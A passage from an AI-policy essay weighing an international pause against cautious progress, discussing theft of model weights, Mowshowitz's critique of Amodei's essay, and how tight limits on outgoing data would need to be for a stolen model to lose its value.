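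The disagreement depends mostly on how hard alignment is, which better network security can't settle. But protecting the model weights matters to both plans. A country with a 6- to 12-month lead loses it the day somebody steals the leading model, so it has to secure the weights before it can use that lead to proceed cautiously.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful companies can make the risks very small. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". However, he agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, such as chip controls.

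An international pause looks unlikely soon. In September Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about the dangers of AI, but Trump then said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported.

A long pause would also require labs to set tighter limits on outgoing data, which protect a model only if it is out of date by the time a thief has copied it all. If the best models stayed the best for five years, a stolen copy would keep its value for that long, and the daily cap for a one-terabyte model would have to fall from just under five gigabytes to about half a gigabyte. The pause would give labs more time to build such defences and thieves more time to get past them.
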